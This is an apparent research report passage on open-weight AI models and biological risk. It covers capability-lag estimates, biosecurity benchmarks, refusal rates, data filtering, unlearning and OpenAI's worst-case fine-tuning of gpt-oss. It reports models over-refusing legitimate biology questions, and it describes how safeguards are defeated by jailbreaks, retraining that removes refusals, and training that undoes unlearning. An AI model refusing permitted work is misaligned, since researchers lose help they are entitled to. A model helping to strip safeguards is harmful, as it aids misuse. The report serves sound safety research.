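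UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results, and there are good reasons to expect biology to be different. A developer can check automatically whether a program works and use millions of such checks to train a model, but checking advice about a laboratory experiment usually requires laboratory work. Open-weight models might therefore catch up more slowly in biology than in programming. However, much biological knowledge is in published papers, which any developer can include in its training data, so only tests of biology itself can show which effect is stronger.

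### What biology tests have measured

Nobody appears to have published a capability lag for biology calculated the way Epoch and UK AISI calculated theirs. The closest is a study of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is a loose estimate for a single model, but it does not suggest that open-weight models are years behind in biology.

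Much depends on the tests. Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026) describes a review by two Epoch researchers of how eight AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, test for biological risk. Three benchmarks dominated:

- **The Virology Capabilities Test**, from SecureBio, has questions about what went wrong in a virology experiment. Many require practical knowledge that people usually pick up in the laboratory. Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own specialty.
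- **LAB-Bench**, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers everyday research skills such as working with protocols and genetic sequences.
- **The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark** has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* considers the virology test the most relevant of the three to making a pathogen. FutureHouse did not design LAB-Bench to measure dangerous abilities. In one group of its questions, the model has to find artificial errors that the designers inserted into published protocols. Epoch AI doubts that these resemble the errors people make in practice, and points out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The multiple-choice benchmark covers hazardous knowledge only as a textbook would.

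Leading models now score close to the maximum on LAB-Bench and on the multiple-choice benchmark. Both are therefore poor measures of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because an open-weight model could match a closed model's scores and still be much less useful to someone doing biological work.

SecureBio has built harder tests. In one, AI agents carry out biosecurity-relevant tasks on a computer, including programming laboratory robots. In another, they design proteins with specialised software. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that agents can use the design software effectively but apply their knowledge inconsistently over a project with many steps.

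In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased model whose developer had switched off its biological filters. The model scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's question-based tests. It also did well on the tasks for agents, though those results were less conclusive. If SecureBio ran the same tests on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and published the scores, outsiders could begin to estimate how far those models lag in biological ability. SecureBio would not need a special arrangement with the developers, because the weights are public.

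Even these tests measure only knowledge and computer-based work. Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. Trials with human participants address that question more directly.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) compared open and closed models on one question about a technique for preparing patient samples. The molecular biologist Joshua Quick wrote the question and graded the models' reports. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at their highest effort settings, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's report cost five cents. A single question with a single grader proves little about the models' ability in biology generally, but it shows that open-weight models can do useful specialist research when the task is to read and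 weigh published papers.

### What governments and think tanks have found

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains no dedicated test of hazardous biological ability. Its general science benchmarks mix biology with other subjects. Its one biology benchmark measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether the answers are correct. A detailed but wrong answer could therefore score as highly as a correct one.

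CAISI's other work on Chinese models has the same gap. Its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek tested cyber skills, software engineering and general science. The GLM-5.2 report gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 90.4% on GPQA Diamond, one point below GLM-5.2, but this score again covers three sciences, not just biology. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 both deal with cyber capabilities.

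The US government has also sometimes been slow to publish its test results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held the results for months. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out within days. An open-weight model spreads most quickly just after release, so a report published months later can inform policy but cannot affect the decision to publish the weights.

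The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reviewed the models of seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai). In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) concludes that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. In his summary, he writes more tentatively that the systems "raise concerns" about biological weapons. He also found that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all weeks or months late.

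Remler argues that testers should measure what Chinese systems can already do, not only how far they trail American ones. A model that can help a novice make a known weapon is dangerous even if a better model exists. The lag is also of little use for judging danger unless people know when the leading models became dangerous.

OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to apply its High safeguards for biology as a precaution is a rough reference point. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after that decision. If biological ability keeps pace with general ability, the best open-weight models had passed the level at which OpenAI took that precaution by June 2026. No published test confirms that biological ability has kept pace.

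The table lists the published estimates. For an individual open-weight model, the lag is the time between its release and the release of the closed model that performed about as well.

| Area | Tester | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI | Average across models | About 3 months up to October 2025; about 4 months since January 2026 |
| General ability | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
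| Cyber, all tests combined | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Cyber, short tasks | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber, long attacks | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Biology | SaferAI | GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | "A few months", with no exact figure |

### Why the lag is short

Second-tier developers can build on others' work. DeepSeek described in *Nature* how it trained R1, and Moonshot published a technical report on Kimi K2. Such publications save later developers some trial and error. Even when a leading company keeps its methods secret, the release of its model shows competitors that a certain ability is achievable, which makes the cost of pursuing it easier to justify.

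That cost also falls over time, because chips get faster and researchers find ways to train a model of the same quality with less computation. A smaller company can therefore reach an ability later for much less than the leading company paid to reach it first.

**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Remler uses the term "adversarial distillation" when a Chinese company copies the capabilities of a superior American model this way, at a fraction of the original cost.

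It is hard for outsiders to prove that a company has distilled another developer's model. Researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence by themselves, because the internet now contains a lot of chatbot-written text that a developer can collect without querying the original model.

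Distillation could also explain where open-weight models fall short. The Decoder suggests it as a possible reason Kimi K3 trails so far on the hardest cyber tasks. A model trained on another model's answers learns most about the kinds of questions its developer asked, so it may do worse on rare and difficult problems.

A stronger model's biological safeguards might limit what a competitor can distill from it. If Claude or ChatGPT refuses a hazardous question, the competitor cannot collect a useful answer. The competitor's model could still learn general biology and better reasoning from answers to harmless questions, and combine these with hazardous information from its own training data. Filters on closed models may therefore slow the spread of dangerous biological ability somewhat, but they cannot stop it if the open-weight developer trains on unfiltered scientific papers. No published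 experiment seems to have measured this effect.

### What GLM-5.2 will answer

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's cyber or biology tasks, even though SaferAI used it through Z.ai's own service, where the company could have run filters. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

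Refusals on a hosted service are usually weak evidence of how the downloaded weights will behave, but a complete lack of refusals is stronger evidence. If neither Z.ai's service nor the model itself blocked any of the tasks, a downloaded copy would presumably not block them either.

The Next Web describes the biology tasks as dual-use, meaning that legitimate researchers would want help with them too. Z.ai may have decided that its model should provide that help, so a rate of zero on such tasks may reflect the developer's choice more than any technical weakness. It also does not mean that the model would answer someone who openly asked for help with a weapon.

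CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 support this distinction, at least for cyber. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten technical tasks that involved building an attack but stated no malicious purpose. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail than the American models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

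CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without extra filters, as a private user would. It tested the American models as the public receives them, with their filters on. The results therefore measure how much protection each product provides in ordinary use, but not how well each company trained its model to refuse. CAISI treats the results for open-weight models as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse them, because it left their refusal training intact.

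High refusal rates can make a model look safer than it is. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get round the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed models.

### BioTIER and the difference between caution and over-refusal

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures both whether models refuse dangerous questions and whether they answer harmless ones, because a model that declined every biology question would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless to biologists. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides the benchmark's 542 prompts into three groups, according to who should receive an answer.

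| Group | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of topics with the highest potential for mass harm | No general user |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers only |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions that touch on risky subjects | Everyone |

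Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The specialists varied the prompts' length, tone and directness so that a model could not score well just by reacting to alarming words. Some prompts appear to come from a novice and others from an expert. The harmless group includes questions close to the boundary, such as general questions about a dangerous subject, because an overcautious model is likely to get these wrong.

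SecureBio ran the benchmark on 52 models released by ten developers between 2022 and 2026. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 100% on prompts that models should not answer for a general user. A few highly capable closed models refused the most, while every open-weight model refused less than half.

Some of those answers may reflect a reasonable view about research. More than a third of the prompts that models should refuse are in the dual-use group, which SecureBio itself would open to verified researchers. An open-weight developer cannot verify users, so it might choose to answer these prompts for everyone. But that choice cannot explain the whole result. If each prompt counts equally, a model that refused everything in the Catastrophe Avoidance group and answered everything in the dual-use group would score about 63%. The best open-weight model scored under 50%, so it must have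 answered at least 51 of the 249 most dangerous prompts.

The 90-point spread still exaggerates the differences in danger. Many of the models that rarely refused were old or small, and such models may contain little dangerous knowledge. BioTIER records whether a model complied, not whether its answer was accurate or useful, though SecureBio plans to add a measure of quality. The main concern is a model that combines high ability with few refusals. Identifying one requires both BioTIER scores and tests of biological ability, and the ability tests are missing for the leading open-weight models.

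SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available, and it cites the four-month lag in general ability as support. The argument may be right, but it depends on a similarly short lag in hazardous biology, which SecureBio's refusal data cannot show.

The models differed much less on harmless prompts. Many answered all of them, and the lowest score was 75%. The models that refused the most dangerous prompts tended to refuse a few more harmless ones, mainly those close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. SecureBio concludes that developers could fix much of this by defining the boundary more clearly, without giving up protection against dangerous requests.

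While SecureBio was still collecting results, Google added refusals to the Gemini 3.1 Pro API. The model's score on dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, with no loss on harmless ones. This is good evidence that a developer can improve safety without making a model less useful for ordinary biology, at least with filters on its own servers. It does not show that an open-weight developer could do the same, because the improvement came from the API.

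Researchers who work on pathogens may encounter more over-refusal than these scores suggest. Opus 5.5 refused Quick's question about a legitimate technique for medical samples, and bede.im reports that earlier Claude models sometimes refused basic questions about DNA. A benchmark with 144 harmless prompts can include only a few from any one specialty, so a model could score close to 100% and still refuse a particular laboratory's harmless questions every day. These researchers have a practical reason to switch to open-weight models, which consistently answered biology questions, according to bede.im.

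Marshall and colleagues warn that people with bad intentions could also switch between models, since models refuse different topics, and gather from several what no single one would provide. They therefore want developers to agree on a common boundary. BioTIER does not yet test attempts to get round safeguards or prompts in languages other than English, so these results only describe how models respond to direct requests in English.

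The scores can also change quickly. Over the three months in which Gemini's score rose, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. SecureBio therefore keeps a public tracker and plans to update it regularly. An old score for a closed model may no longer describe the current service. A downloaded model changes only if someone modifies it, and the published score then no longer applies to that copy.

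## Experiments on safeguards built into model weights

Refusal training stays with a downloaded model but is fairly easy to undo. Researchers have therefore tested filtering training data as a sturdier safeguard, along with two methods applied to already trained models. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge a model has acquired, and tamper-resistant training is meant to make the model hard for others to retrain for harmful purposes.

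Most of these experiments use stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as questions about sensitive but harmless biology, or medicine as a whole. They show how well a method removes a subject from a model, but give only indirect evidence of how much harder the method makes a biological attack.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered data, then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or UK AISI. All the models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), so any large difference in what they knew should come from the filter.

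The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for technical terms that another language model had extracted from papers on sensitive biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked whether each remaining document dealt with a hazardous topic. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

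In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase, which contained more specialised material. Using the classifier in the final phase cut that share to 4.96%.

To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

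| Test | Unfiltered model | Four filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% to 36.8% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% to 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% to 57.9% |

On the second version of the benchmark, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their general ability was nearly the same as the unfiltered model's, with three of the four scoring slightly higher. But the unfiltered model had learned little hazardous biology either, because the researchers stopped training once it reached 50% on the original benchmark. The experiment therefore shows only that filtering can keep a weak model from learning a subject.

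The researchers then simulated an attack by training the finished models on scientific text about the filtered topics. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this training for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and 300 million tokens. The researchers estimated that this was more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best existing methods applied to finished models.

The researchers also trained the filtered models further on harmless text from Wikipedia, and the models' hazardous knowledge did not increase. The same training quickly removed the protection from models safeguarded by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Companies often adapt open-weight models to their own documents, so they could accidentally remove a biological safeguard that relies on circuit breaking.

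### How large a barrier is 10,000 steps?

The hostile training took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding good training material to be harder. The benchmark and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would require more expertise. That figure includes writing the test questions, so it probably overstates the cost of collecting text alone. The researchers say nobody has established how the effort spent on such a dataset affects the result.

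Casper, O'Brien and colleagues are more doubtful in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026), a review that shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*. They say it is unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier. Even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Because altered copies of a model circulate, a safeguard also has to stop the most capable person willing to publish an altered copy. Filtering the training data still helps, since that person would have to find the missing material and successfully train the model on it, not just remove its refusals.

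### When the user supplies the missing information

A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the user pastes in a document that contains it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues created 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, so the researchers recommend combining the two methods. No defence they tested withstood supplied documents and further training together.

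This weakness matters more for current models than for the small ones in the experiment, because many current models can search the web. OpenAI has found that browsing substantially improves its models' results on biological risk tests. The developer of a closed model can filter what the model retrieves, but someone running a downloaded open-weight model can connect it to any search tool or collection of papers.

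O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a document, a person can find it too, which limits how much the model adds. They also designed their test to be easy enough that someone without expertise could answer each question after reading the abstract. The test shows that a filtered model can read a short passage, but a real project would require it to find many papers, identify the ones that are wrong and combine the rest into a workable plan.

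Experts search the scientific literature better than novices because they know what to look for, and models that know more about a subject may also search it better. If so, filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data would make a model less useful to an attacker even when it has a search tool. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested this in large models.

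### What later experiments show about scale

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered medical content out of the training data instead of hazardous biology, because models this small learn too little about hazardous biology for a filter to make a measurable difference. They compared removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done, with removing only the medical words and phrases within documents.

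Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. Removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents increased the difference in computation to about 7,000-fold. On two medical exams, the filtered models did little better than guessing.

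Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap from filtering widened on the removed subjects, which included virology, but stayed small on everything else. Their test of hostile training used about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

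These later studies add evidence that filtering can keep working as models grow. But their largest models were smaller than those in Deep Ignorance, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning also varies between experiments. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed only 1.5 times as much text to restore medical knowledge after filtering documents as after unlearning, but 13 times as much after removing individual words and phrases. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They needed 85 to 92 million tokens to restore it after filtering and 13 million after unlearning. Filtering was more durable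 in both experiments, but the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not apply to every filter and model.

Results were less encouraging for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has roughly 120 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the Deep Ignorance models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI filtered the model's training data for hazardous content and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. They found that it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way.

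OpenAI's comparison doesn't replicate Deep Ignorance at a larger scale, because OpenAI halved some datasets instead of removing them, and a large model may learn a fact from the remaining copies. The two models may also have differed in other ways. The result suggests a developer can't assume that a mild reduction in biology data will have a noticeable effect, but it doesn't show whether a thorough filter would work in a model this large.

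Researchers are also studying filtering in models that work with biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests how much computation it takes to recover a lost ability.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues argue that refusal rates don't show what a determined attacker could do after downloading the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tested a version trained for misuse. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

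OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers removed the model's refusals and trained it to do as well as possible on biology, but did not release this version.

OpenAI researchers then compared the altered gpt-oss with a non-refusing version of o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level for biology in its Preparedness Framework, so if the altered gpt-oss was less capable than o3, it should be below High as well.

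On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In four further tests run by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. These margins are small, so the conclusion might not hold if OpenAI underestimated o3 or if an attacker could train gpt-oss more effectively.

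The second comparison concerned marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. OpenAI tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable, although its lead was often small. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 at finding errors in protocols. It led clearly on laboratory-procedure questions that biologists had written from their own unpublished work.

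OpenAI did not give its rivals' models the same hostile training, so their worst-case versions were probably more capable than these scores suggest. This makes the test more cautious, because it exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. But OpenAI may have underestimated the worst-case gpt-oss, because its specialised training data was limited and it didn't restore the hazardous documents it had filtered out.

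Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The researchers also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of acceptable releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, can still reach a dangerous level. They expect that even small open-weight models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

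A developer can use a test like this to decide when to keep the weights private, but the test does not make a released model harder to misuse. It is still a higher standard than measuring refusals. Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a hostile training test before release. DeepSeek later promised to test without service-layer safeguards, but that may not include hostile training.

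### Unlearning, tamper resistance and removable modules

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a finished model, while fixing a gap in a training-data filter requires a new training run. But Casper and colleagues found that when outside researchers tested treatments for finished models, none withstood more than several hundred steps of hostile training. Inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

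One likely reason is that unlearning hides knowledge more than it removes it. *Deep Ignorance* supports this, since circuit breaking lost its effect after training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) makes the same point about unlearning and current safety training in general.

Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks while the developer is still adjusting the model, which should make the model robust to an attacker's changes. But each method prepares the model for only a narrow range of attacks, and the methods that resist attacks best tend to damage its general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method out of their comparison because it was expensive, delicate and harmful to other abilities.

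Researchers are also developing models with removable modules. During training, hazardous documents mainly update a separate part of the network, which the developer deletes before release. *Gradient Routing* (2024), an early test, used this approach to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Even after some retraining, the model's error had risen nearly six times as much on hazardous biology text as on ordinary educational text.

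Removable modules can compensate for some of the documents that a filter misses, because training tends to send similar material to the same part of the network. They also let a developer make several versions of a model in one training run. For example, it could publish weights without the virology module and offer the full version to vetted researchers through its own service. Roland and colleagues estimate that making five versions this way takes a fifth of the computation needed to train five filtered models.

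| Method | What it changes | What it withstands | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | What the model learns in the first place | Up to 10,000 steps of hostile training in one study, but not supplied documents | Under 1% more computation; loss of many harmless documents | O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters |
| Unlearning | How a finished model processes a subject | Direct questions and, with circuit breaking, supplied documents; little further training | Cheap to apply; can damage related science | O'Brien and colleagues' tests of circuit breaking |
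| Tamper-resistant training | How a finished model responds to later changes | Several hundred steps at most in outside tests | More complex training; often a loss of knowledge and fluency | Outside tests reviewed by Casper and colleagues |
| Removable modules | Where in the network the model stores a subject | About as much hostile training as filtering, in small tests | About 6% more computation in Shilov and colleagues' test | Roland and colleagues, up to 5 billion parameters |

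Filtering hazardous material out of the training data has the strongest evidence of withstanding retraining. Circuit breaking is the only method with a positive result when the model is given hazardous documents. Neither replaces refusal training, because a model that lacks hazardous knowledge may still try to help with a harmful request.

Filtering training data could make refusal training harder, since a model may need to recognise a dangerous subject to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford found that this depended on the type of filter. When they removed individual medical words and phrases, the model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more unrelated requests. When they removed whole medical documents instead, the model had trouble telling medical questions from unrelated requests and refused both at similar rates.

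### Does filtering harm legitimate biology?

The usual objection to filtering is that dangerous and beneficial biology overlap too much to separate, and filters do remove a lot of harmless material. According to Shilov and colleagues, the filter in Deep Ignorance caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Much of the harmless material it flagged was probably about biology, since the filter searches for biological terms.

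The measured effects are smaller than this suggests. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical words and phrases slightly reduced their models' ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. It also harmed biology less than removing whole documents did when both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge. Part of the problem is therefore that current filters are crude, and better classifiers could reduce it.

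The reassuring general scores in Deep Ignorance are weaker evidence about the model's abilities in biology. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that they saw no harm to unrelated abilities. They tested harmless biology separately, using school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. Researchers in these fields are the most likely to notice a loss, since a model can pass a college biology exam and still be a poor assistant to someone developing a vaccine.

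The filter is designed to remove virology knowledge that researchers working on treatments need. They can recover some of it by giving the model relevant papers or training it on their own data, but an attacker can do the same. If a developer made the filtered model useless for virology under all conditions, these researchers couldn't use it for their work either. The developer could avoid this conflict by giving vetted users access to a fuller version, but only if it kept that version's weights private.

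The objection is stronger against unlearning. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and patterns of reasoning inside a model. When standard unlearning methods change the weights involved in hazardous tasks, they can also weaken the model's performance on harmless ones.

Another concern is who decides which subjects to remove from a model. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the techniques for filtering out dangerous subjects could also suppress historical events or political views. Developers therefore have a reason to publish what they filter and why, although a very detailed account could help an attacker identify the missing material.

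### What developers have adopted

Few developers say enough about their training data for outsiders to judge these safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the open-weight language model families released in 2025 that were among the most downloaded as of October that year. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in only a few sentences, and some of those passages concerned later stages of training. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned neither method, though a developer may use a safeguard without describing it.

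Moonshot has since filtered its cyber data, but Casper and colleagues see little commercial incentive for developers to build such safeguards. A developer that filters biology data pays for the work and may disappoint some scientific users, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never use its model.

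## Specialised biological models released openly

Like chatbots, specialised AI models that predict or design biological sequences could be misused. Universities and research institutes make most of these models and often publish them for anyone to use.

A genomic model such as Evo 2 learns by predicting the next letter in long stretches of DNA, as a language model learns by predicting the next word. It can then estimate what a mutation does. If changing one letter makes a gene look much less like the genes found in nature, the change probably damages the gene. The model can also write new DNA sequences.

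Other models work with proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. RFdiffusion designs new proteins for a chosen purpose, such as attaching to a molecule that a drug needs to block. Both tasks are ordinary in drug research, but some of the same abilities could help someone modify a pathogen.

### Why company frameworks rarely reach them

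Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in April 2026, reports 1,196 models released since September 2024, found by searching about 34,000 papers. Universities made the vast majority, followed by research institutes and companies. Companies made a much larger share of the 72 models Epoch AI considers notable. The count probably misses many models that drug companies keep in-house.

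A safety framework binds only the company that wrote it, so most of these models fall outside one. Only 2.5% of the 1,196 models had a documented risk assessment before release. Frontier language models made up 60% of those assessed, leaving about a dozen specialised models.

The frameworks also suit chatbots better than biological tools. Zakaria (2026) notes in the slides *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that existing frameworks concentrate on measures such as content filters and refusals. Some proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but the largest biological training runs use about a hundredth as much computation as those of frontier language models. Epoch AI thinks that a lack of good data limits progress in biology more than a lack of computation does, so a small model trained on the right data could be more dangerous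 than a large one.

Self-regulation is also harder to organise. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that a handful of companies produce the leading language models, whereas many research groups in different countries produce biological tools. A company can still restrict its own tools. Google DeepMind, for example, limits access to its protein design model AlphaProteo to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

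### What the surveys counted

The same report cites two figures that commentators often repeat together: only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, and 61.5% of the top-performing tools with high misuse potential were fully open source. The figures come from separate surveys that measured different things.

Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described a dataset of more than 360 models and reported that fewer than 3% had any safeguards. It counted data filtering, refusals, access controls and risk evaluations as safeguards, so a model could count as safeguarded because its developers had tested it, even if nothing prevented misuse.

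In a larger count in 2026, Epoch AI found that a similar share of models, 3.2%, had safeguards, but more than half of those were frontier language models. Among all other models, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models, roughly six of which had filtered their training data. Epoch AI didn't assess whether any of the safeguards worked.

A model without a safeguard isn't necessarily dangerous. Nearly half of the models in the 2026 count design proteins or small molecules, and a model that predicts how well a drug attaches to its target may not need a biological safeguard. The count may also slightly understate how many models have safeguards. A language model extracted the information from most of the papers, and Epoch AI's staff checked every model reported to have a safeguard, but not every model reported to have none.

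The 61.5% figure comes from the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. Their researchers collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, from vaccine design to predicting the properties of pathogens. They narrowed these to 367 with potentially advanced capabilities, and then to 57 that covered a range of tasks and technical designs.

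RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored 57 tools on their capabilities relevant to misuse and on their maturity and availability. Based on the combined scores, it rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 required no immediate action.

"High misuse potential" therefore means a Red score, and 61.5% is eight of 13 tools. Reclassifying one of those eight as partly closed would lower the figure by almost eight percentage points. Availability is also part of the score, so an open tool should be more likely to score Red than an equally capable restricted one, which explains some of the openness among Red tools.

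The index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). This means that developers were not generally keeping the more dangerous tools more private.

| Survey | Models or tools | How the researchers chose them | Main result |
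|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | More than 360 | Mainly recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact | Fewer than 3% had any safeguards |
| Global Risk Index, 2025 | 57, from an initial 1,131 | Advanced tools covering a range of tasks and designs | 13 were Red, and eight of those were fully open source |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1,196 | Published papers on models released since September 2024 | 3.2% had safeguards, or 1.4% without frontier language models |

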